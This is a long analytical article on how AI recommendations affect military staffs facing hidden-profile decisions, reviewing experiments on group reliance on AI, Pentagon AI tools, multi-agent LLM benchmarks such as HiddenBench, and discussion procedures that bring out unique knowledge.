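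Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their diagnoses. The equivalent for a staff is whatever its officers know that the common files omit. A staff choosing which decisions to delegate cannot tell from an overall accuracy of 95 percent which ones the AI will get wrong. If an AI uses nothing but the common files and judges them perfectly, it errs only when the files support the wrong decision. Officers who have read the same files would usually make the same error, so their agreement with the AI cannot show that a decision is safe to delegate.

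## What experiments with AI-advised groups and officers have found

The calculations so far assume that officers give an AI's verdict some weight when they discuss a decision together. Only experiments can show whether people do this, and two teams that compared groups with individuals reached opposite conclusions.

### Groups that followed the AI more than individuals did

Chiang and colleagues recruited 326 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The AI was COMPAS, a commercial risk score that several American states have used, not a language model. Of the workers, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups, which had to agree on each answer in a text chat. Each group was meant to have three members, but dropouts left 43 groups with two.

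Everyone saw the same eight facts about each defendant, such as age and earlier crimes, along with the AI's prediction. They practised on eight defendants and learned how often they and the AI had been right. Then they judged six more without feedback and earned 40 cents for each correct answer.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Matched it when the AI was right | 63% | 76% |
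| Matched it when the AI was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct answers | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The last row on matches with the AI measures over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. Groups did this more often than individuals, but they also followed good advice more often, and the small difference in accuracy was not significant. COMPAS was right about 57 percent of the defendants in the pool. At that rate, the groups' extra agreement with COMPAS raised their accuracy by about seven percentage points when it was right and lowered their accuracy by between six and seven when it was wrong.

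With an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, the same shifts would have raised accuracy by about nine points. In a hidden profile, a group that more closely follows an AI limited to the shared facts can only become less accurate.

The chat logs suggest why groups agreed with the AI so often. Many groups began by discussing its prediction, although the chatroom encouraged this by displaying the prediction as the first message. Some members cited the AI to support their own view, and others reminded the group of what it had predicted. When members could not agree, they sometimes adopted the AI's prediction. One wrote: "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

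Tie-breaking alone could account for most of the difference. Suppose each member independently leans towards the AI's answer 60 percent of the time, as the individuals did. If groups of three follow their majority, they will match the AI about 65 percent of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If pairs adopt the AI's answer whenever they are split, they will match it 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.4²). With 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, the average is 74 percent, close to the 73 percent Chiang and colleagues observed.

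The same calculation gives 77 percent when the AI is right and 65 percent when it is wrong, compared with the observed 76 and 68. This is only a rough check, because members looking at the same defendant will not form their views independently. But it shows that groups can follow an AI more than individuals do even if no member trusts it more than before. The calculation also predicts that the pairs caused most of the effect, which separate figures for pairs and groups of three could test.

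Groups sometimes rejected the AI's wrong predictions, and when they did, they were more confident in their answer than individuals who did the same (4.09 compared with 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect that this happens when one member has a strong opinion. In one group, a member thought the case could go either way and mentioned the AI's prediction. Another objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first had been as a juvenile, and the others came to agree.

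That objection relied on facts that were on everybody's screen. An engineer who contradicts an AI with something only he knows would not have that advantage.

Groups whose members judged defendants differently relied on the AI less. Before the experiment, each person had judged a set of defendants alone, which showed how much race and the seriousness of the charge influenced their predictions. The 13 groups in which every pair of members differed sharply in these influences matched the AI 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the other 79 groups. However, the 13 groups were no more accurate than the others.

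Chiang and colleagues warn against concluding much from so few groups. Group size may also have distorted the comparison, since a group of two counted as diverse if its members differed, while in a group of three each member had to differ from both others. Members of diverse groups differed in their habits of judgement but had the same facts about the defendant.

### Groups that followed it less

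In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that an AI misled groups less than it misled individuals. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles, each with four possible answers, and advice from what looked like a chatbot. The researchers had written its replies in advance, 13 correct and six incorrect. The first nine were all correct, to build trust.

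Students worked with the AI either alone or in groups of four. Everyone first had a minute to answer each puzzle privately. "AI-first" groups then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to discuss it. "Group-first" groups talked for a minute and agreed on an answer, then had another minute to reconsider it with the AI's advice. Students working alone had two minutes with the AI.

| | Correct before discussion or AI advice | Correct at the end |
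|---|---|---|
| AI-first groups | 58% | 79% |
| Group-first groups | 50% | 75% |
| Individuals with the AI | not reported | 69% |
| The AI by itself | | 68% |

Both kinds of group scored higher than the AI, though not significantly. Natali and colleagues measured what they call automation bias by whether people who had the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one. Group members did this less than individuals, and members of group-first groups did it less than members of AI-first groups. The group-first groups were also more likely to stick to a wrong answer when the AI had the right one.

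The four-point advantage of the AI-first groups is less than one puzzle out of 19. These groups also started from a higher score and had twice as long to consider the AI's advice. Natali and colleagues conjecture that an early discussion may entrench the group's opinion and lead it to disregard the AI's advice, but the unequal time could explain the result just as well.

The study's greatest weakness is its small number of groups. The paper gives the number as six, but its statistics fit seven, with three AI-first and four group-first. One unusually able group could produce the difference between the two formats.

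Natali and colleagues also conclude that talking to peers improves performance more than anything else, but this is hard to see in their figures. Only the group-first format separates the effect of discussion from that of the AI. In those four groups, discussion reduced total errors from 38 to 32, and the minute with the AI then reduced them to 19.

### Why the two results may differ

The studies differ in so many ways that both could be right. The most relevant difference for a staff is that Natali's students committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. In Chiang's experiment, members saw the AI's prediction from the start, so it could shape their first opinions. The hidden-profile experiments showed that people tend to defend a choice they have already made, which makes them less likely to abandon a right answer after bad advice but also less likely to correct a wrong one after good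 advice.

The tasks also differ in whether an answer can be proved. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, and a group can check the AI's reasoning in the same way. No one can prove that a defendant will reoffend, so a divided group has less basis for settling its disagreement and more reason to accept the AI's prediction. A staff comparing courses of action is more like the group judging a defendant. But discussion alone removed only six errors in the group-first groups, so the students were evidently not very good at showing one another why an answer was right.

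Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Chiang and colleagues counted every final answer that matched a wrong prediction, including those that people would have given anyway, while Natali and colleagues counted only switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

Neither measure would work well for a hidden profile. In the two-route example, all four officers prefer North before they see the AI recommend it. None of them switches from a right answer to a wrong one, so Natali's measure would record no harm, even if the recommendation persuaded the engineer not to mention the bridge. Chiang's measure would count the decision as over-reliance, but it would also do so if the officers had ignored the AI and failed for the reasons groups usually fail at hidden profiles. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need groups with no AI advice and a record of what members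 said.

### What an assistant's words do to a conversation

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, recorded what team members said as they worked on a puzzle by video for 40 minutes. The 20 teams, with 69 people in all, had to discover the hidden rules that made a treasure chest cursed, for example that its gems did not touch. A voice assistant called the "Puzzle Master" played prerecorded messages at fixed intervals. The researchers varied whether it gave useful hints or misleading and irrelevant ones, and whether it sounded human or robotic, with five teams for each combination.

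The puzzle used unfamiliar symbols with no standard names, so teams had to decide what to call them. Riedl and colleagues tracked how often members used the assistant's word for an object before and after each message, and compared objects the assistant had just named with objects it had not. If a team switched from "diamonds" to "gems" just after the assistant said "gems", while the team's other words stayed the same, the assistant was the likely cause.

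On average, a message raised the use of the assistant's word for the main elements of the puzzle by six percentage points. The effect varied with the type of assistant, as their regression implies:

| Assistant | Change in use of its words for the main elements |
|---|---|
| Human voice, helpful | +15 points |
| Human voice, unhelpful | +11 points |
| Robotic voice, helpful | +6 points |
| Robotic voice, unhelpful | −1 point |

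Even unhelpful robotic assistants influenced their teams, which picked up the assistants' words for minor objects. Most participants did not regard the assistant as part of the team, and they generally did not trust it, so people can apparently adopt a machine's vocabulary without believing what it tells them.

The result on attention matters more for shared-information bias. Teams talked significantly more about an object just after the assistant had mentioned it. A staff that hears an AI summary of the paved road and the woods may likewise spend longer on them. This may leave less time for the fuel point, but that is an inference, because Riedl and colleagues did not measure which subjects lost attention or count facts that only one member held. Every team had an assistant, and its title may have given it some authority.

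Another of their experiments suggests that the influence can continue after people stop using the AI. Ninety-seven people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had told it to be warm with some participants and formal with others. Afterwards, each participant discussed the work with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used. On average, participants' remarks contained 3.00 words that their own version had used and 2.79 that the other version had used.

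That is about one extra word in every five remarks, a small but statistically significant effect. An officer who consults an AI alone and then goes to a meeting is in a similar position. He may bring some of its phrasing, although the experiment cannot show that he also brings its conclusions or leaves out his own facts.

### Cadets and serving personnel

Online workers and students have little reason to treat advice as an officer would. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy for future officers, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person worked alone. They had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft, and judged from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Then they usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst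 and could change their answer.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The paper gives the rates as 14 and 23 percent in one place and 6.5 and 11.6 percent in another, but the ratio is similar. The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of the easier trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

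A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft and so had less reason to take advice. During practice, they got 77 percent right, while the civilians got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. The researchers also surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when more people had used AI. The cadets were volunteers from a single course.

The cadets switched more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of cases) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the testing description as a sign of good calibration, and outside the laboratory a well-tested system does deserve more trust. In the experiment, however, they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the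 cadets could not use the description to judge whether a particular answer was right. Calling a headquarters' system thoroughly tested might increase the system's influence in the same way, even on questions that the tests never covered.

Serving soldiers may be even more sceptical. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept advice because it comes from an algorithm. This reluctance was greatest when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage, and it weakened when the system explained its recommendations.

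This seems to conflict with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such approvals were probably wrong. But people who know researchers are studying them may also take more care than they would during a long shift in wartime.

Two other studies are less informative about reliance on AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. These are the kind of senior officers who lead staffs, but what they say about trust may not match how they use advice. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that observed people making choices about lethal force in realistic simulations. Its researchers concluded that people may sometimes ignore an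 AI's data entirely, contrary to what most of the field assumes.

Trusting a system too little can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

These findings are evidence against the simplest worry, that officers accept whatever a machine recommends. They are weaker evidence about a staff with a hidden profile. A soldier who doubts a target recommended by an AI is resisting advice to do something grave that he had not proposed himself. In the two-route example, the AI recommends the route every officer already prefers, so nothing prompts them to be suspicious. Officers who would question a recommendation for South might therefore accept one for North. None of these experiments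 tests this inference.

Experience with a reliable system could make this worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If hidden profiles are uncommon, a staff may encounter one only after the AI has been right many times in a row.

### The experiment that is missing

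No known published experiment divides facts among the members of a group, gives them an AI recommendation and then counts which unique facts they mention. Some come close. *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, for example, builds on hidden-profile research, but its AI steers the discussion without recommending an option. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), groups received a recommendation and an AI argued against it, but all members saw the same facts about each defendant.

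A direct test would use groups of four officers, with each officer representing a staff section. Everyone would receive a common file that favours the worse course of action, and each officer would also receive a private file. All the files together would favour the better course. Officers would keep their papers, as they do at work, so that poor memory could not explain the result.

Each group would then work under one of three conditions:

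| Condition | What officers read before the meeting | What the AI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Their files only | Nothing |
| AI with shared facts | Their files and the recommendation | The worse course |
| AI with all facts | Their files and the recommendation | The better course |

The AI's recommendation should name a course of action without giving reasons. If an AI with all the facts explained its choice, every officer would learn the others' unique facts, and there would be no hidden profile left to study. Other groups could receive a summary of the common file with no recommendation. Comparing them with the groups that received a recommendation would show whether any harm comes from repeating the shared facts or from recommending an option.

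Researchers would record whether each officer mentions each of his unique facts, how early, and whether anyone repeats it. They would also ask for private preferences just before and after the meeting. The people who code the transcripts should not know which condition a group was in, so someone would first have to remove every reference to the AI.

Counting mentions is better than using the final decision, because groups without an AI already fail to solve most hidden profiles. If 18 percent of them succeed, as in Stasser and Titus's experiment, and a misleading recommendation cuts this to 8 percent, researchers would need about 174 four-person groups per condition, or nearly 700 officers, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

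Detecting a change in the share of unique facts that officers mention takes far fewer groups. Suppose officers normally mention 40 percent of their unique facts, the recommendation lowers this to 30 percent, and the share typically varies by 20 points from group to group. About 63 groups per condition would then be enough. If every group worked through all three conditions, with a different scenario in each, and groups that mentioned more in one scenario tended to mention more in the others (a correlation of 0.5), 32 groups, or 128 officers, would be enough.

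That design requires scenarios of equal difficulty. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) describes hidden-profile problems in two matched versions, scored on a continuous scale instead of as right or wrong. In its groups, a leader gathers information from the others and makes the final decision, much as a commander does. The order of the conditions would have to vary, and officers should not learn the right answers until the end, since a group that knew an AI had just misled it would be more wary in the next round.

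If officers mention fewer unique facts after a recommendation based on shared facts than they do without an AI, the recommendation is keeping them from sharing what they know. If they mention just as many but choose the better course less often, they are sharing the facts but giving more weight to the AI's recommendation. There may also be no difference, as the scepticism of the Israeli personnel suggests. The AI with all the facts could even lead officers to share more, because a recommendation that contradicts everything in the common file gives them a reason to ask what else their colleagues know.

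## What headquarters planning tools know, and what stays with the officers

In the experiment proposed above, the researchers decide which facts the AI receives. In a headquarters, the facts it receives depend on which networks it can reach, how the information is classified and what officers have written down. A system limited to the common files can only repeat shared information, but one that had every officer's facts might find the better course of action by itself.

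### What the tools read and who sees the answers

GenAI.mil is the U.S. military's main portal for commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026. By then, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had counted more than 1.7 million users among its 3 million personnel. About three weeks later, the department's top AI officer cited more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). Either use grew quickly after the new models arrived or the two figures count different things. Neither figure measures how many users plan operations.

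ChatGPT Mil supports "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning and logistics, Lopez writes in the official article *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Users work with chats, files, projects and customised versions of the model. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini are all cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Gemini also checks its answers against stored Google search results, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

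Agent Network, which the department launched in June 2026, is closer to a commander's decisions. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the Pacific, Southern and European Commands as partners. According to the press release quoted by Defense One (2026), the network's agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". The release adds that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. These statements describe the network's purpose and do not measure its performance.

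Richards and Arrington report in War on the Rocks that in a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system built courses of action in under a minute, and its solutions scored 97 percent for viability. Viability here roughly means whether a plan could work with the fuel and forces available. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. However, the trial was a two-week sprint, and a single vendor had standardized the data, cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software was given the problem. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

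| Tool | What it reads | Who sees the output | Where it enters planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Mil and the other GenAI.mil models | Unclassified material from users; for Gemini, also stored search results | The person who asks, and anyone he or she passes it to | Document work at any step |
| Agent Network | Intelligence and operational systems | Commanders | From campaign planning to strikes |
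| The Nellis system | Data that the vendor had prepared | Operators in the trial | Developing courses of action |

The Nellis score cannot show whether the system would solve a hidden profile. In the two-route example, both roads are usable, so a plan for either would count as viable even if the staff had missed the better one. Because the vendor prepared the data, the trial also did not test whether the system could obtain facts that only one officer knows.

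An answer from GenAI.mil goes first to the officer who asked for it, so the portal is not automatically a common AI source, but it can still reproduce the hidden profile. Suppose each of the four officers opens a separate chat and types in everything he knows. Each chat then contains three points for North and two for South, and all four are likely to recommend North. Lopez notes that users can get a first, second and third opinion from three models, but if all three are given the same five facts, their agreement adds little new evidence.

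If the staff instead keeps its files in one shared project, or builds one custom agent for the whole headquarters, every officer consults the same source. GenAI.mil supported more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). An option from Agent Network would also become shared information once the commander passed it to the staff.

### Facts that never reach a file

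In the two-route example, the new fuel point is probably already in a logistics database. The other three unique facts could all stay out of the system, for different reasons.

The intelligence officer's report about enemy patrols may be compartmented, meaning only named people can read it. Even an ordinary classified report is off limits to the models on GenAI.mil. Other military systems can use classified data. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that the military used Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's Claude to sift classified data in real time during the war in Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief also wants to take GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, Edwards reports.

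Officers would not gain access to more reports just because the system did. If the system recommended South because of a compartmented report, it could not show that report to officers without clearance. They would see a recommendation that contradicts most of what they know, without the best reason for it, and might well reject it.

The civil affairs officer learned about the empty villages from a telephone call, and he may not write it down until the evening. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) writes that national security agencies document their tasks rigorously, but that some Pentagon staff tasks still begin "spontaneously, verbally, or partially formed". A field headquarters probably leaves more unrecorded, because people there visit units in person and have less time to write.

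The engineer may have judged the bridge by eye, after years of looking at bridges, and be unwilling to file a load figure he can't prove. He may also have doubts, for example about the survey team, that he would share with a colleague but not put in an estimate. The Army's template has space for facts and assumptions, but no obvious place for a suspicion about a fellow soldier's work.

Estimates also go out of date at different rates. Canter warns that uneven automation can leave interdependent teams working at very different speeds. If software refreshes the intelligence estimate every minute while the engineers update theirs each night, a planning tool will combine current information about the enemy with the previous night's information about bridges.

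A tool that reads most of the staff's files could make the remaining gaps harder to notice. An officer who knows that the system has his estimate may assume that it also has the fact he learned an hour ago, and so not mention it. People make this assumption about their colleagues, but that they also make it about an AI is conjecture.

### One AI with every estimate

In the best case, an AI could still solve the hidden profile before the officers meet. If it read all eight facts in the two-route example, it would find South ahead by 5 to 3. If it listed its reasons, every officer would learn what the other three knew. It would have no colleagues to please, and it would read the facts together instead of defending a choice made after seeing half of them. Most people in Faulmüller's experiment who read one complete list chose correctly.

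The AI would not need a perfect set of files. Suppose it has the four shared facts, and each unique fact has a probability f of reaching it. South leads if at least three of the four arrive, which has probability

4f³(1 − f) + f⁴

This is 31 percent at f = 0.5, 65 percent at 0.7, and 95 percent at 0.9. The figure was 18 percent for a meeting where officers mention each fact with probability 0.4 and all the shared facts come up. So a headquarters whose officers record more than they say aloud could gain a great deal from a system that reads everything. But the estimates would have to contain the facts themselves, because an AI that read only the four sections' conclusions would find four recommendations for North.

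The formula assumes that each fact reaches the files independently of the others. A busy night or a broken network link could keep all four out at once. The facts that arrive last are often the ones that change a plan.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and tested 15 language models on it. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time on average, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 98 percent.

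On three of the tasks, the researchers also tested 96 people in groups of four. When everyone had all the facts, 60 percent of participants were right before any discussion, compared with 73 percent for the model GPT-4.1. When the facts were divided among the group, 38.5 percent of participants were right after 15 minutes of group chat, far below the model's score with all the facts.

However, Li and colleagues chose their tasks in a way that makes the models look better. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidates, and the researchers kept the 57 that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some. The other eight tasks came from earlier human studies or the researchers themselves. The benchmark therefore leaves out most tasks that GPT-4.1 failed even with complete information, whereas real staff problems are not filtered this way.

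Babu and colleagues found a much worse result on a second set of tasks, also written by a language model, about planning group trips. Across 12 models, agents given all the facts but no discussion were right 37 percent of the time, while agents that each had part of the facts and spoke in a fixed order were right 50 percent of the time. Babu and colleagues suggest that a model can overlook facts or fail to connect them when they all arrive in one long text. Discussion also gave the agents more chances to reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the facts. A full set of staff estimates could cause a similar problem, since officers complain that the long form is hard to digest.

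### Several agents that each hold a part

A headquarters might give each section its own agent, loaded with that section's files, and let the agents confer, rather than build one system that reads everything. Access rules and the habit of each section looking after its own data would encourage this. The hidden profile would then recur among the agents, because each would hold information the others lack.

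HiddenBench was designed mainly to test such groups. In one task, the leaders of a village must choose where to evacuate. Everybody knows that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the trails. Each of the four agents also has a clue that the others lack. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third has heard that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Only the driveway to North Hill is safe, but each clue means little without the other clue about the same route, so an agent has no obvious reason to mention it.

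When the facts were divided among them, agents answered the benchmark's tasks correctly only 30.1 percent of the time on average after discussion. Li and colleagues found that the agents tended to settle on whatever the shared facts suggested before they had discussed the rest. Larger or more capable models did not reliably do better. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 67 percent, but variants of GPT-5 did little better than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower when the facts were divided than when it had all of them.

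More discussion did not solve the problem. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 11 percent after 5 rounds, 23 percent after 15 and 13 percent after 20. Telling them that others might have different information raised their score to 37 percent, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 47. Groups of seven were right 2 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for groups of three. However, each size was tested on only a handful of tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

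Li and colleagues then made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 4 to 93 percent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17 to 98. The agents could combine the facts well once they had them, whereas most people in Faulmüller's experiment kept a wrong first choice even after reading everything. One possible reason for the difference is that the agents' discussion prompts did not restate their first votes, so they had less to defend.

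A milder rule also worked well. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the strongest evidence before voting. Scores for the three models tested this way rose to between 73 and 80 percent. But their starting scores on these 18 tasks were strangely low. Gemini-2.5-Flash started at 17 percent on them, compared with 55 percent on the whole benchmark, so some of the gain may come from the choice of tasks or a difference in set-up.

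### Steering what the agents say

Consilience, a method Babu and colleagues published in 2026, leaves the facts divided among the agents and controls the discussion instead. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each answer. The program then estimates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message repeated old facts or added new ones, how long the discussion has run, and whether the group is agreeing too early. It uses these estimates to decide whether to have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, contribute a new fact, or speak up after saying little. The first two requests go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least.

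Before acting, the program compares the proposed step with the alternatives, using a formula that scores how badly the discussion is going. Lower scores are better. The "regret" of a step is the gap between the score it would produce and the lowest score any available step would produce. To limit regret, the program replaces any proposal whose regret exceeds a threshold calibrated on earlier discussions. The statistical guarantee covers only one round at a time, and only the program's own formula. Babu and colleagues make clear that it does not guarantee that the group's final answer is right.

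The table shows how some of the models tested in the two 2026 papers performed on HiddenBench.

| Model and year of release | Facts divided, ordinary discussion | All facts given, no discussion | Facts divided, Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 35% | 61% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 28% | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (2025) | 67% | 98% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 43% | 95% | 100% |
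| Average of Babu's 12 models | 27% | 70% | 83% |

The Gemini figures count individual agents that chose correctly, while the others count tasks on which the group's vote was right. The Consilience column uses the program's simplest version, which follows fixed rules. The models available to troops on GenAI.mil in late 2026 may differ from any of these.

On average, Consilience did better than giving every agent all the facts, but much of that lead comes from small models that did poorly even with complete information. Agents with all the facts also had to answer immediately, while the others had several rounds to revise their answers. For the strongest models, the two approaches had similar results.

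The statistical safeguard contributed little to these scores. The same 12 models averaged 83 percent with it and 82 percent without it. Removing the step that calls on quiet agents reduced accuracy the most, followed by removing the step that asks for new facts. As in the forced-disclosure test, the agents mainly needed something to make them share the information they had.

Both methods can only bring out information the agents have. If the civil affairs officer never typed in the details of his telephone call, his section's agent cannot report them, however well the program questions it.

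### Fewer officers, or the same number

Once a system can search and combine the files, a commander may ask whether the headquarters needs so many people. Richards and Arrington argue that AI should shrink the part of a staff that produces information and leave the part that coordinates and answers for it largely intact. They would make the deepest cuts in work such as combining intelligence reports and updating estimates. Experienced officers would stay, but they would question the machine's analysis instead of producing their own.

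Advocates of a small headquarters argue that it needs less equipment, sends out fewer signals for an enemy to detect, and can disperse and move more easily. They add that each new specialty, such as cyber or space, has to reconcile its work with all the others, so the burden of coordination grows quickly. The collective sampling formula also gives some support for a small staff, because shared facts have less of an advantage among four officers than among eight.

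Automating staff work can lose information that officers pick up while doing it. Richards and Arrington say that collecting data and assembling briefings take many hours without drawing on anyone's judgement. But an officer who telephones a unit for its fuel figures may also hear that its drivers are exhausted. If software collects the figures, nobody makes that call, and the staff may not learn about the drivers.

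Suppose the staff in the two-route example drops the civil affairs officer, and the remaining three mention each unique fact with probability 0.4. If nobody else learns that the villages are empty, South can lead only if all three remaining unique facts come up, and the chance of that falls from 18 percent to 6. If the AI collects the fact and tells everyone, South needs only two of the other three, and the chance rises to 35 percent. Cutting the post could therefore help or harm the decision, depending on whether the AI collects what the officer would have learned. If the staff then cut a second officer and nothing replaced either lost fact, the two routes would be level even if the remaining officers told one another everything.

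Richards and Arrington know their plan has risks. Officers may trust polished output they didn't build and can't easily check. A staff may forget how to plan without the machine, and a small staff has little backup if it loses a section chief or its network link. An enemy could also feed the system decoys and false signals. Someone who has driven through the valley might notice that the system's picture is wrong, but the plan has to keep that person on the staff and allow time for the drive.

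Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn that relying on AI may gradually weaken the skill commanders need to see what the AI has missed. Commanders learn to grasp a confused situation quickly by repeatedly judging such situations for themselves. If their colleagues have all learned from the same models, they may miss the same things. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue this from military theory and have not measured any such decline. They do cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80 percent of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. Reliance was much lower in the aircraft-recognition experiment described earlier.

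GenAI.mil's three competing models partly address the risk of relying on one AI source, since different models may make different mistakes. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a defence official who likes Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, so staff may keep using more than one model. Using several models cannot make up for a gap in the files that all three read. Officers who have talked to different people and visited different places can still disagree for reasons that no model would supply.

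Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to choose one headquarters and test different staff designs there. A trial that counted only hours saved and viable plans, as the one at Nellis did, would not detect facts that get lost before reaching the commander. The organisers could instead choose a few important facts, give each to only one officer by telephone or during a visit, and record how many reach the commander in each design.

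## Discussion procedures that bring out unique knowledge

A headquarters that tracked a few planted facts this way would learn how many it loses and would want to lose fewer. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tried to improve how groups discuss their information, mostly in studies of students and without any AI. In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) argue from this research that a group with a hidden profile has to discuss and think about its information more intensively and with less bias. Many procedures get members to say more, but fewer improve the decision, and a commander should judge them mainly by that.

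Averages across studies don't help much in choosing a procedure because they can combine different ones. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch counted a discussion as structured if members followed a fixed format or were simply told to share information.

### Telling everyone who knows what

A fact that only one officer knows may go unmentioned because nobody else knows to ask for it. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) gave three-person groups a homicide mystery in which each member's version lacked some of the critical clues. In some groups, the researchers told everyone which member had additional information about each suspect. These groups mentioned more of their unique clues and were more likely to pick the right suspect. Warning individual members that they would receive more information about one suspect had neither benefit.

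So it seems to matter that the others know who the expert is. A colleague who knows that the engineer has studied the southern bridge can ask about it and has some reason to believe the answer, even though he can't confirm it. Baumann and Bonner (2013) similarly report in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* that groups discuss information more thoroughly and weigh it better when all members know who is expert in what.

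The experiment named an expert for each suspect. The equivalent in a staff would be to name an expert for each course of action, which is more specific than the fields officers already know one another to have. For example, the chair could announce who has driven the southern road and who has spoken to the villagers there. The announcement takes about a minute, but the chair first has to find out who these officers are and may overlook the one with the decisive fact.

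Naming experts could also cause friction when the expert is a captain and the decision-maker is a colonel. In two of the studies in *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024), people expected less success and saw less fairness when they knew that someone other than the best performer had the power to decide. The paper proposes that these reactions lead to worse decisions. A commander can reduce the problem by openly asking for the captain's opinion and explaining why he accepts or rejects it.

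### Saying that a right answer exists

In the murder-mystery experiment described earlier, from *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve the case and others believed the evidence was insufficient. When the critical clues were unique, 67 percent of the first groups found the culprit, compared with 35 percent of the second. The groups that believed they could solve the case also talked more about the critical clues. A group that expects a definite answer has a reason to keep looking for missing information, while a group that expects to make a judgement can stop once its members agree. Van Ginkel makes the related argument in a dissertation that groups often fail to see that their task requires them to exchange and combine what they know.

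Believing that a correct answer exists does not always lead a group to find it. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) told every group that one job candidate was clearly the best and entered the members of successful groups in a prize draw. Only 7 percent of the groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite chose the right candidate. Greitemeyer and colleagues gave their groups the same assurance and paid for correct answers, and those groups also solved 7 percent of their hidden profiles. One possible reason is that one more good point about a job candidate changes the comparison only a little, whereas a single clue can clear a crime suspect.

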